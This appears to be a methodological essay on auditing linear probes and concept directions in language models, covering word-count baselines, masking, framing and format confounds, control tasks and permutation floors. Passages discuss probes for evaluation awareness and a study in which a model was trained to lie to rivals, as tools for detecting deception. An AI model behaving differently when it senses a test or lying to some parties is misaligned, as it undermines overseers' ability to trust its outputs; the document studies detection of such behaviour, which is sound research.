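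How well word counts predict the label varies widely by concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), they reach AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaking, where slurs and stock phrases reveal the label. For sentiment they reach 0.83, against 0.97 for a method that uses activations, because counting words doesn't capture that "not bad" is praise. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports 0.84 to 0.97 for word counts on sycophantic answers. Its activation probes score 0.01 to 0.03 higher than word counts on a Gemma model and 0.03 to 0.08 higher on a Llama model.

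The margin on Llama in that paper shows that the probe uses something word counts don't capture, which might be meaning but might also be word order or layout. The paper treats the margin as a sign that the activations contain something that can't be recovered from the text alone, but this can't be right as stated, because the model computes its activations from the text.

A low baseline can mislead too, because word-count classifiers need many examples. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the toxicity score was 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled texts and 0.836 with 500. An auditor with 25 pairs may get a score near 0.5 because the classifier has too few examples to learn which words matter. With so few pairs, reading them is better protection.

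Clean texts are hard to write at scale, as the word audit of Feature Stories shows. Word counts alone separate the two poles of a concept pair with a median AUROC of 0.986, and the figure exceeds 0.90 for 92% of pairs. Common function words explain little of this, since the median fell only to 0.984 when Scherbakov and colleagues deleted the 107 most frequent ones. Shuffling the labels lowered the AUROC to between 0.48 and 0.50 in the pairs they tested, so the procedure doesn't inflate the score. The pairs that are hardest to separate by word counts tend to be those whose poles use similar words for different things, such as egoism and altruism, at 0.719.

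When the baseline is high, a direction based only on vocabulary could also get a high AUROC on these texts. A high AUROC is therefore not enough to determine whether a given direction relies on words, though the high baseline doesn't prove that it does.

### Masking the telling words and rebuilding the direction

The next step is to remove the most telling words and check whether the direction remains. Scherbakov and colleagues ran this masking test on ten pairs that span the range of word separability. They ranked the English words in each pair by the difference in how many stories from each pole contained them, then replaced 30 words per pole. For example, "survival" occurred in 52 stories about self-preservation and 21 about selflessness, and could be replaced with the filler noun "place".

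| Concept | Cosine after masking the 60 telling words | Cosine after masking 60 other words (control) | AUROC of word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Self-preservation | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Unit and dimensional analysis | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Universalism | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Utilitarian push | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

After masking the telling words, the other five concepts had cosines of 0.94 to 0.97, so "utilitarian push" is the clear exception. It probably belongs to the trolley-problem dilemmas, which use a small set of objects, so a few words may recur in nearly every story. The word-count score doesn't predict how much masking lowers the cosine. Self-preservation and unit analysis have the same cosine even though their scores are at opposite ends of the range.

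The smaller differences in word frequency that remain after masking can separate the texts almost as well as the full vocabulary did. Suppose each of 1,000 words has an average count a tenth of a standard deviation higher in one of the two sets. If the counts are normally distributed, a separation of $d$ standard deviations gives an AUROC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One such word gives an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. If the words vary independently, $n$ of them together have a separation of $0.1\sqrt{n}$, which for 1,000 words is about 3.2 and gives an AUROC of 0.987. Masking 60 of the words lowers the AUROC only to 0.985.

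Real vocabularies are less even than this, and the 60 most telling words will matter more than 60 average ones. Running the word counter again on the masked texts would show how much more. Scherbakov and colleagues report its score before masking but not after, so readers can't tell from the cosines whether the masked stories were still easy to tell apart by their words. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news corpus, is a better example to follow. It uses a linear word counter because each word then has a single visible weight, and the auditor can delete the words with the largest weights. Deleting more and more words, and rebuilding the direction each time, would show whether the cosine falls with the word score or stays high as that score drops.

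Masking has other weaknesses. If one pole loses more words than the other, its stories contain "thing" and "place" more often, and these fillers can become a new cue. The model can also predict the missing word from context. In "I'm so thing, that was my fault", the residual stream may well represent "sorry" anyway. The control words in this experiment only had to occur in five stories, so they were probably rarer than the telling words, and masking them probably changed less of the text.

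A falling cosine is also ambiguous, because removing "survival" from a story about self-preservation removes some of the meaning along with the word. The cosine of 0.78 for "utilitarian push" therefore doesn't prove that its direction was lexical. Rewriting the texts avoids some of this problem. The auditor gives a language model a list of the words that give the concept away and asks it to rewrite the texts on both sides of the contrast without them, keeping the meaning the same. Rewriting both sides makes the rewriter's habits cancel out. Pushing the word score all the way to 0.5 may be a mistake, though, because for many concepts the only texts that pass would be ones in which no reader could find the concept.

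The choice of writer deserves as much attention as the choice of words. When Scherbakov and colleagues compared directions built from the stories of two different models, the median cosine was about 0.87, compared with about 0.95 when they held out a language and about 0.92 when they held out a genre. Changing the writer turned the typical direction further than masking did for nine of the ten concepts. The directions still classified the other writer's stories almost perfectly, with median AUROCs of 0.993 to 0.998, so the change would not have been visible from classification scores alone. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) includes a check for this by having two open models each write a full set of emotion stories, then extracting vectors from both models on both sets.

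### Varying the framing

For some concepts, researchers keep the task text fixed and express the concept in the words around it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs in which the same task appears once as a test and once as an ordinary request from a user. According to the paper, the resulting direction is unlikely to capture unrelated features because the pairs match in style, length and topic. Matching removes the task from the direction, but the framing is then the only difference left, so the average includes all of the framing's wording along with the concept.

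In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much that wording matters. Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary deployment, combined them into all 36 possible pairs, and wrapped the same task texts in each. The directions came from ten open models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

Two directions built from the same pair of framings, on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs of framings had an average cosine of 0.37. More tasks wouldn't have helped, because even one task gave a direction with a cosine of 0.9925 to the one from the full set. An auditor who checks only whether the direction is repeatable across tasks will therefore find it highly consistent, even though it largely reflects the wording.

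Noël splits the variance of the directions into a part common to all framings (27.3%), a part specific to the evaluation framing (39.9%) and a part specific to the deployment framing (31.5%). These shares imply that the average cosine of 0.37 is itself a little generous. It includes comparisons in which the two directions share one framing, and for directions that share neither, the expected cosine is only about 0.27. They also show what averaging can achieve. If the auditor uses $k$ framings on each side and averages the resulting directions, the framing-specific parts shrink, and the common part makes up roughly

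$$\frac{0.273}{0.273 + (0.399 + 0.315)/k}$$

of the squared length. That is 53% with three framings on each side and 70% with six.

The common part may still not be the concept, because it includes any words that all the framings share. Noël prints three of the deployment framings, and all three include a denial that anyone is grading or reviewing the session. One reads "There is no grader in this loop", and another states that nothing is "scored". The evaluation framing paired with them mentions supervisors and monitoring but not scores. In the contrast with the second of these deployment framings, "scored" therefore counts *towards deployment* at the embedding layer, the opposite of what an auditor would want. This is the same mistake as using "no hidden" in the benign stories. A better deployment framing would describe ordinary use without mentioning tests.

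The choice of framing also changed conclusions about models. Noël scored each direction on 400 other prompts labelled as testing or deployment, using the layer where the AUROC was furthest from 0.5, then correlated the scores with model size across four Qwen2.5 models. The 36 correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the framings, and 21 were positive. The same evaluation framing gave +0.94 when paired with a description of an agent halfway through a job, −0.02 with a description of a production service, and −0.82 with a private chat. Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek had earlier reported correlations of opposite sign, both within this range.

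Four models are very few for a correlation, so the spread could have been noise. Noël checked by recomputing each framing pair's slope on separate halves of the 400 prompts. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.87 after a correction for the smaller samples, so each pair of framings does produce its own trend. The correlations also took both signs in two further model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably would take about nine framings, if models really differ as much as the published scores suggest. On the much smaller differences measured among the Qwen2.5 models, no number of framings would be enough, although that estimate itself rests on only four models. (Word counts also separate the 400 test prompts almost perfectly, which is a problem with the scores rather than with the framings.)

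Some of this reflects meaning rather than word identity, because a private chat and a half-finished job are different situations, and a model that understood both perfectly would represent them differently. Either way, the experiment shows that one pair of framings can't stand for the concept. Text that is identical on both sides of the contrast changes the direction far less. Scherbakov and colleagues presented their stories in five formats, such as a bare text or an assistant's reply, and the average cosines between the resulting directions ranged from 0.90 to 0.98 across three models.

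### When the format goes along with the label

A text's layout can give the answer away as much as its words can. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes that separate test prompts from ordinary use. The test prompts usually come from benchmarks, with multiple-choice options or structured word problems, while the ordinary ones are free-form chat. Devbunova added test prompts written as free-form chat and ordinary prompts written in benchmark format, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

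| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark format** | questions from three standard benchmarks | real user prompts, rewritten by DeepSeek-V3 as benchmark questions |
| **Free-form** | opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | real user prompts |

A probe trained in the usual way, to separate benchmark questions from free-form user prompts, classified 94.5% of the reformatted user prompts and none of the dialogue lines as evaluation. Length doesn't explain these results, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two training sets. Formal language doesn't explain them either, since user prompts rewritten in an academic tone but without the benchmark layout almost never triggered the probe. After training on all four groups, the probe misclassified 7.2% of the reformatted user prompts and classified all the dialogue lines correctly.

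For a difference in means, the effect of filling in the table follows from simple algebra. Let being evaluated add $m$ to the activation and the benchmark format add $s$. The usual contrast gives $v = m + s$. With equal numbers of texts in all four cells, it becomes

$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(m + s) + m\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s + 0\big] = m$$

The format cancels because it is equally common on both sides, although the cancellation is exact only if the two effects simply add.

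The 94.5% is strong evidence against the usual training set. The 7.2% is much weaker evidence that the new probe detects evaluation, because the source of the texts still predicts the label. Both deployment groups come from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, and both evaluation groups come from other datasets. A probe that had learned to recognise ShareGPT would produce the same four numbers. The perfect score on the dialogue lines is a reason to suspect this, because they are the first turns of ordinary conversations and it's hard to see what in them could indicate a test. DeepSeek-V3 had also rewritten texts in only one of the four groups, so the probe could be using its style as a cue for deployment.

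When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the questions, it sometimes filled in an answer too. The usual probe flagged 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites before Devbunova removed these answers and 94 to 95% afterwards, so the answers had been hiding part of the probe's flaw.

### Why a perfect coincidence can't be corrected afterwards

If a confound is present in every text with the concept and absent from every text without it, no analysis of those texts can separate the two. Suppose every apology contains "sorry" and no other text does. Each apology then adds $m + s$ to the activation, where $m$ is the meaning component and $s$ is the word component, and the data determine only that sum. For any vector $t$, the components $m + t$ and $s - t$ would produce the same activations. Standard statistical corrections fail for the same reason. Regressing the concept label on the word label leaves a residual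 of zero for every text, so the corrected data cannot be used to build a direction.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this situation perfect aliasing and demonstrates it in a small game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials to detect the true bit is identical to one trained to detect the prescribed answer. On rival trials the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to one.

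In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through reinforcement to lie to rivals every time, the probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 for truth on rival trials. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them despite the first probe's low score. However, the prompt states the bit outright, so the second probe may be decoding a retained copy of the prompt. The mixed training set was also about twice as large, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels.

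The auditor also can't predict which of the two labels a probe will follow. In two other models that had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes with perfect accuracy on held-out ally trials scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. Testing on more texts of the same kind can't show which label a probe follows, because the two labels agree on those texts too.

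Linear regression can separate the effects of a concept and a confound that almost always occur together, but the estimates become much less certain. If the correlation between the two is $r$, the uncertainty about the concept's own effect is $1/\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ times what it would be with uncorrelated labels. In a balanced set where the two labels agree on 95% of texts, $r$ is 0.9 and the factor is 2.3. At 99% agreement, the factor is 5. Almost all the information for separating the two effects comes from the few texts where the labels disagree, so extra writing effort should go into those. For the apology direction, ten apologies without "sorry" and ten spelling guides that quote it would help more than another thousand ordinary apologies.

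## Control scores: how well a readout does without the concept

Even carefully matched contrast texts usually differ somewhat in vocabulary, so an AUROC of 0.9 means little until the auditor knows what the same procedure would score without the concept. To get this control score, the auditor removes the concept from the labels, the input or the direction, keeps everything else the same and reruns the evaluation. Removing it from the labels tests whether a trained probe could have memorised its answers, removing it from the input tests whether the words are enough to predict the label, and removing it from the direction tests whether almost any direction would do well on the test set.

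### Random labels for words

Researchers train probes to predict a word's part of speech from a model's activations. High accuracy doesn't necessarily show that the model represents grammar, because a probe that can recover the word from the activation could memorise that "dog" is a noun and "of" is a preposition. Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

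The control task measures how well a probe can memorise words' labels. Each distinct word form gets a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags used in the real task and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Dog" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to identify the word and memorise its label. The best possible accuracy is the share of test tokens whose words also occurred in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

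On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the MLP could have learned almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes them. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to regularize a probe, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

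The MLP often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the treebank labels it singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP's extra capacity let it combine a cue for plurals with a cue for names, which a linear probe is less able to do.

### A prompted model that solved the control task

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found that control accuracy measures more than the probe's own ability to learn random labels. They tuned a prefix of 200 trainable vectors, placed before the text, so that GPT-2 itself would produce the tag as its next token, instead of training a classifier on GPT-2's activations. They ran the prefix and two ordinary probes on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

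| Method | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity | Control task, random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 35.8 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 45.7 |
| Tuned prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 7.7 |

The prefix has the lowest selectivity of the three. Yet it learned almost nothing on the random-weights copy, even for real parts of speech, where its accuracy was 13.1% and always guessing the most common tag would get 12.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. A trained model makes its input words easy to look up, and the prefix can use this.

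This suggests that selectivity is not a property of the probe alone. But a method that can attach arbitrary labels to three quarters of the tokens could still have got part of its 94.3% by memorising words.

### Why a difference in means passes easily

A difference in means can memorise much less, because no training step adjusts it to reduce errors. The auditor also usually builds it from one set of texts and scores it on another. Noël therefore argues that probe capacity isn't the concern with these directions.

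High selectivity is also weak evidence against a word confound in the texts. Suppose every apology in a test set contains "sorry", no other text does, and a direction responds only to that word. Its AUROC is 1.0. If the auditor gives every word a random label and builds a new direction by the same recipe, "sorry" is one word among thousands and the score drops towards chance. The control task scrambles the link between words and labels, which is the confound here, so selectivity is high even though the original direction responds only to a word.

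In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) predicted parts of speech from sparse autoencoder features of Llama-3-8B, taken near the end of the network. Accuracy was 0.88 on real tags and 0.54 on random ones, and they concluded that lexical identity plays a minor role. But a probe on the input embeddings, which contain no context, also reached 0.88, so the word alone was enough for that accuracy. Embeddings of nouns resemble one another, which helps a probe with real tags but not with random ones. The 34-point gap shows that the probe did more than memorise an arbitrary list, but showing that it used context would require higher accuracy than the embedding probe achieved.

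### Shuffling labels within the confound

A control can also keep the confound's link to the label and scramble everything else. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) did this for token position in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took activations from a model's written-out reasoning, inserted each one into a run where the model answers immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe predicted these outcomes with an average AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks. But activations from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often, so the probe might have detected only each activation's position in the reasoning.

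The first control follows Hewitt and Liang and gives each position a fixed random label. Probes reached 0.615 on it. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so every position keeps its true success rate but the labels no longer match particular questions. Probes reached 0.552, roughly the score that position alone gives here. The real probe's lead of 0.284 must come from something other than position.

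An auditor could do the same with words by shuffling labels only among texts that share a telltale word. Of the 400 English stories about admitting or hiding error, the auditor would leave the labels of the 39 that contain "sorry" unchanged and shuffle the labels of the other 361. "Sorry" alone would then give an AUROC of about 0.60, and a direction would have to score higher than that. If every apology contained "sorry", the shuffle would change nothing and the direction's lead over the control would be zero, which would rightly warn the auditor. The method can only handle a few words at a time, because few texts share the same combination of many words.

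### Information beyond the words

The obvious way to allow for vocabulary as a whole is to score the words on their own and subtract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, explain why this can mislead. Write $B$ for a word-identity baseline, such as the input embedding, $\phi$ for the representation under study and Perf for a probe's performance. The usual comparison is

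$$\text{Perf}(\phi) - \text{Perf}(B)$$

Suppose 90% of the words in a corpus have their usual part of speech and 10% an unusual one, such as "run" as a noun. A probe that knows only the word gets 90%. A representation that encodes the tag only in the unusual cases might get 25% on its own, so the subtraction gives −65 points. Yet the representation contains exactly what the words lack. Conditional probing gives the probe the baseline in both runs:

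$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi]) - \text{Perf}([B;0])$$

The brackets join two vectors end to end, and the zeros only keep the input the same size. In the example, the words and the representation together get 100%, for a result of +10 points. With unlimited data, conditional probing never gives a lower figure than subtraction, because a probe with both inputs need not use $B$. For coarse part-of-speech tags in ELMo's second layer, subtraction gave 0.16 bits and conditional probing gave 0.20.

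The bits come from a measure of usable information. Fix a family $V$ of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and let $H_V(Y \mid B)$ be the lowest average value of $-\log_2 p$ that any of them can reach, where $p$ is the probability it assigns to the correct label $Y$ on the basis of $B$. The conditional information is

$$I_V(\phi \to Y \mid B) = H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid B, \phi)$$

Ordinary mutual information wouldn't work here, because activations can't contain more information about the label than the text does. An encrypted document contains all the information in the original, but a linear classifier can't extract it. Restricting the classifiers makes the measure reflect how accessible the model makes information.

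For a concept direction, $B$ can be a text's word counts and $\phi$ the readout, which is a single number. The auditor trains one logistic regression on the counts and another on the counts plus the readout, then compares their average loss on held-out texts. If the loss is 0.40 bits without the readout and 0.25 bits with it, the readout adds 0.15 bits.

That result would rule out single-word counts as the whole explanation, though the extra 0.15 bits could still come from word order or layout. The readout will seem to add more than it does if there are too few labelled texts to train the word-count classifier. Hewitt and colleagues also used conditional probing to compare layers, and found that part-of-speech information beyond the word itself stays accessible deeper in the network than subtraction suggests.

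### Scoring the text alone

A text-only baseline is useful on the test set as well as on the contrast texts. Noël ran one on 400 prompts that researchers use to score evaluation-awareness directions. The "testing" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the "deployment" prompts are real user requests. A classifier using 725 word counts separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, while length alone gave 0.595. With shuffled labels, the word-count classifier averaged 0.515, so the procedure itself adds almost nothing to the score.

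The most influential words were "choice", "choices", "would", "say" and "something" on the testing side, and "write", "message", "de", "me" and "that" on the other. A reader could probably sort these prompts quickly without considering whether any is a test.

A weak baseline makes a readout look better, so the choice of text features matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses four baselines for a probe that detects authorship: short sequences of characters, single words and word pairs, 14 surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation, and the average input embedding of the text. The averaged embedding is especially useful for concept directions because it captures the similarity between related words, which word counts miss.

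*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compares text classifiers with probes on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "kill" in prompts about killing a Python process and killing a person. When trained and tested on different kinds of XSTest prompts, the best text classifier scored 0.728 and the probes scored 0.878 to 0.931. The paper then applied the same classifiers to prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench.

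| Base model | Probe on XSTest | Lead over text | Probe on OR-Bench | Lead over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.20 |

Three of the four probes lost much of their lead, and the Llama probe lost nearly all of it. The probes also flagged 29 to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't. Text-only baselines therefore need a second dataset, written by different people using a different method. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a starker case, in which probes for malicious prompts exceeded 98% accuracy on familiar data but lost 15 to 99 points on unfamiliar data.

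### Why the floor is above 0.5

An auditor might expect a direction with no concept in it to score 0.5. That would be true on average for a single layer chosen in advance. Studies of evaluation awareness, however, often report

$$\max_\ell \; |\text{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5|$$

which is the distance from guessing at whichever layer $\ell$ is furthest from it. The absolute value turns an AUROC of 0.4 into a score of 0.1, the same as for 0.6, so chance variation can only raise the score. Taking the maximum raises it again.

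Suppose that, with no concept present, a direction's AUROC at each layer varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The typical score, measured as distance from 0.5, is about 0.03 at one layer. The typical best score over ten independent layers is about 0.09, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.59. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so 28 layers count as fewer than 28 independent tries.

In practice the variation is larger than sampling noise would produce, because arbitrary directions really do separate the two kinds of prompt. If the class averages differ by a vector $\delta$ and the activations have total variance $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$ over all dimensions, a random direction separates the classes by $d'$ standard deviations, where on average

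$$d'^2 \approx \frac{|\delta|^2}{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$$

With 1,000 dimensions of variance 1, the formula gives 0.51 when the averages are one unit apart and 0.57 when they are eight units apart. Multiple-choice questions and chat requests differ in so many ways that their averages are far apart, so nearly any direction picks up some of the difference. Using Noël's measurements, the formula predicted 0.570 for a random direction at a single layer, and the observed figure was 0.599 (counting any score below 0.5 as one minus that score). The formula is only a rough guide, since its predictions didn't track the differences between models.

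### From a raw score to an excess over the floor

The floor therefore has to come from running directions without the concept through the same pipeline. A permuted-label direction keeps the texts, the recipe and the choice of layer, and scrambles only which text counts as positive. In the published study by Manek that Noël re-examined, the direction is an average over 204 questions, each with two versions that differ in the answer letter. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for the two versions, the control is

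$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i)$$

with each $s_i$ set to +1 or −1 by a coin flip. Setting every $s_i$ to +1 gives back the real direction.

For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The published score is 0.211, an AUROC 0.211 away from 0.5 at the best layer.
2. Noël draws 200 sets of coin flips and scores each resulting direction, letting each one have its own best layer. The average is 0.148, with a standard deviation of about 0.030.
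3. The excess over the floor is 0.211 − 0.148 = 0.063.
4. Dividing by the standard deviation gives 2.07, just over the two standard deviations that Noël requires.

A readout without the concept reaches 70% of the published score. The remaining 30% looks real, but it depends on the prompt layout. Manek's released notebook contains two layouts and doesn't record which one produced the published numbers. With the other layout, the floor is 0.206 and the excess is 0.005, or 0.18 standard deviations.

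Across four models and both layouts, the floor ranged from 70% to 116% of the published score. For Qwen2.5-7B, the floor was higher than the published score of 0.190 under both layouts (0.220 and 0.203). Three models scored more than two standard deviations above the floor under one of the layouts, but none did under both.

Standard deviations are a convenient summary, but a direct count is safer when the control scores are skewed. If $k$ of $N$ control directions score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is $(k+1)/(N+1)$. It can't go below $1/(N+1)$, which determines how many draws the auditor needs. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) steered models with real and label-shuffled directions and found an average effect of 0.124 for the real ones and nearly zero for the shuffled ones, but it drew only 20 directions per control. Even if the real direction scores higher than all 20, the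 p-value for that comparison is 1/21, or about 0.048, whereas 200 draws would allow a p-value as low as 0.005.

The auditor can also draw directions at random from the whole space instead of shuffling labels. This addresses the broader worry that any vector would score as well. The random directions should change from layer to layer about as gradually as the real one does, because otherwise they have more independent chances of a high score. Noël matched the correlation between adjacent layers, at 0.89, but the random directions still diverged faster across layers that were further apart. The random directions set a higher floor than the permuted labels for directions built from Noël's own framings, so Noël relies mainly on the permuted labels.

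### How much of the concept survives the shuffle

Permuted-label directions also have a weakness as controls, because a perfectly consistent direction would have an excess of zero over them. Suppose all 204 differences $a_i - b_i$ were the same vector. The coin flips would only shrink or reverse that vector. AUROC doesn't depend on length, and taking the absolute value removes the effect of reversal, so every control direction would score exactly as well as the real one.

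In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured this effect in Qwen3-14B by comparing a direction meant to make the model less sycophantic with 320 sign-flipped controls. About a quarter of the controls had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction, and the standard deviation of the cosines was 0.577, compared with 0.014 for random directions. Only four controls steered the model more strongly than the real direction, and all four were close copies of it, with cosines above 0.80.

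The auditor can predict the problem from the pair differences alone. Write $d_i = a_i - b_i$ and let $u$ be the real direction scaled to length one. The standard deviation of the cosines is roughly

$$A = \frac{\text{rms}(d_i \cdot u)}{\text{rms}(|d_i|)}$$

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. $A$ is near 1 when the pairs all differ in the same way and near 0 when each differs in its own way. It came to 0.606 for the sycophancy direction. Adding pairs doesn't help, because the part of the shuffled average that lies along $u$ shrinks at the same rate as the rest. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and texts, the simulated standard deviation ranged from 0.440 to 0.921.

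Luo and colleagues stress that this doesn't invalidate the p-value, since the test still checks whether the real labels do better than random flips of the same pairs. But the control directions still contain some of the concept, so a small excess over the floor may mean only that the control was too similar to the concept direction.

That affects how to read Noël's floors. In Manek's texts, directions from single items agree poorly, with a cosine of 0.138, so the 70 to 116% is probably less inflated than it would be for the sycophancy pairs. For Noël's own framings, a single task gives almost the same direction as the full set. If the control flips labels within pairs there too, the shuffled directions are nearly copies of the real ones. Noël reports that the real direction falls below this floor in three of seven models, which is about what we would expect from copies, whatever the direction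 contains.

Reporting $A$ and the cosines next to the floor takes a few lines of code and no further model runs. Directions built from real but irrelevant labels avoid most of the problem. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* built 38 of these from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How" or is longer than the median, to check whether its safety direction rotated unusually far when a model was retrained. Such directions could also serve as controls for a readout, provided the irrelevant labels don't correlate with the concept.

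### What a high text-only score leaves open

As with the contrast texts, the 0.993 shows that a direction could score well by responding to words, but not whether it does. For example, if "sorry" appears in every apology and in no other text, a word counter gets an AUROC of 1.0, and so does a direction that responds only to apologising.

Noël also points out that the word counter learned from labelled examples of the same prompts it was tested on, while the directions came from other texts, so the comparison can't show that words work better than activations. The published directions did much worse than the word counter, scoring 0.211 and 0.190 (AUROCs of about 0.71 and 0.69). Similarly, in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, word counts separated jailbreaks with an AUROC of at least 0.90, while a probe carried over to a Mistral model reached 0.669. These readouts aren't making good use of the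 words that best distinguish the prompts, though they could still be responding to less useful words.

The text-only score also does not predict how a direction compares with its floor. On a set of harmful and harmless requests used to study refusal, Noël again found a score of 0.993 for word counts, while length alone scored 0.799, compared with 0.595 for the other concept. But the refusal directions exceeded the floor by a similar amount, and across both concepts, only three of eleven combinations of model and concept exceeded it by more than two standard deviations.

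Devbunova rewrote user requests in benchmark format, and a probe for evaluation awareness misclassified them, which showed that the probe was responding to surface form. No control score on the original prompts could have shown this. Conditional probing has the same limitation, because when word counts alone already reach 0.993, a readout can add almost nothing, even if it tracks the concept perfectly.

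## Test sets in which the words and the meaning disagree

Determining whether a particular direction relies on words requires a conflict test, a set of texts in which the telltale words suggest one answer and the meaning suggests the opposite. Devbunova's user requests in benchmark format were a conflict test for layout, and the same design works for vocabulary.

### Four cells, two of them informative

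Take a direction for apologising, and suppose "sorry" is the word that might be driving it. Every text falls into one of four cells.

| | Apology | No apology |
|---|---|---|
| **Contains "sorry"** | "I'm sorry, I broke the build." | "'Sorry' has two r's." |
| **No "sorry"** | "That was my fault and I'll put it right." | "The build finished at noon." |

A detector of the word "sorry" and a perfect detector of apologies give the same results on the texts about the broken build and the build that finished at noon. Ordinary test sets consist almost entirely of texts like these, so both detectors do well on them. Their results differ on the spelling note (a word-only text) and the apology without "sorry" (a concept-only text). The word detector is wrong on every word-only and concept-only text.

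Here are invented results for 1,000 texts:

| Kind of text | Texts | Flagged as apologies | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" and an apology | 450 | 430 | 430 |
| Neither | 450 | 20 | 430 |
| Word-only | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Concept-only | 50 | 25 | 25 |

Overall accuracy is 90% (900 of 1,000 texts), but accuracy on the conflict texts is only 40% (40 of 100). The overall figure is still high because only a tenth of the texts are conflict texts.

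The 40% doesn't mean that the direction ignores apologies. Adding "sorry" raises the share of texts flagged from 50% to 96% among apologies and from 4% to 70% among other texts, an average effect of 56 percentage points. Adding an apology raises it from 70% to 96% among texts with "sorry" and from 4% to 50% among texts without it, an average of 36 points. The direction responds to both, but more to the word. Write $W$ for the average effect of the word and $M$ for that of the meaning, as fractions. If there are equally many word-only and concept-only texts, then

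$$\text{accuracy on conflict texts} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{M - W}{2}$$

A score of 50% therefore means the two effects are equal. Both might be large, or both might be zero, in which case the direction's answers are random. Scores on the ordinary texts distinguish these cases, so the test should include those texts too.

Accuracy also depends on the threshold. The toy direction $0.6m + 0.8s$ ranks spelling guides that quote "sorry" above real apologies that don't use the word, yet a threshold of 0.5 flags both and gives 50% accuracy on the conflict texts. The AUROC of concept-only texts against word-only texts doesn't depend on a threshold. It is 1.0 for a pure meaning detector and 0 for a pure word detector. The toy direction also gets 0, despite its perfect AUROC on the training texts.

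Each cell needs at least about 50 texts. In the invented example, 70% of word-only texts and 50% of concept-only texts are flagged, a gap of about two standard errors. Detecting a gap half that size with the same reliability would take about 200 texts per cell.

### Writing texts that mislead

The words to test come from the word audit of the contrast texts. For word-only texts, the writer can quote the word, use it in another sense or mention an action that nobody is taking. Concept-only texts express the concept without using those words. They are harder to write because many paraphrases introduce another word associated with the concept.

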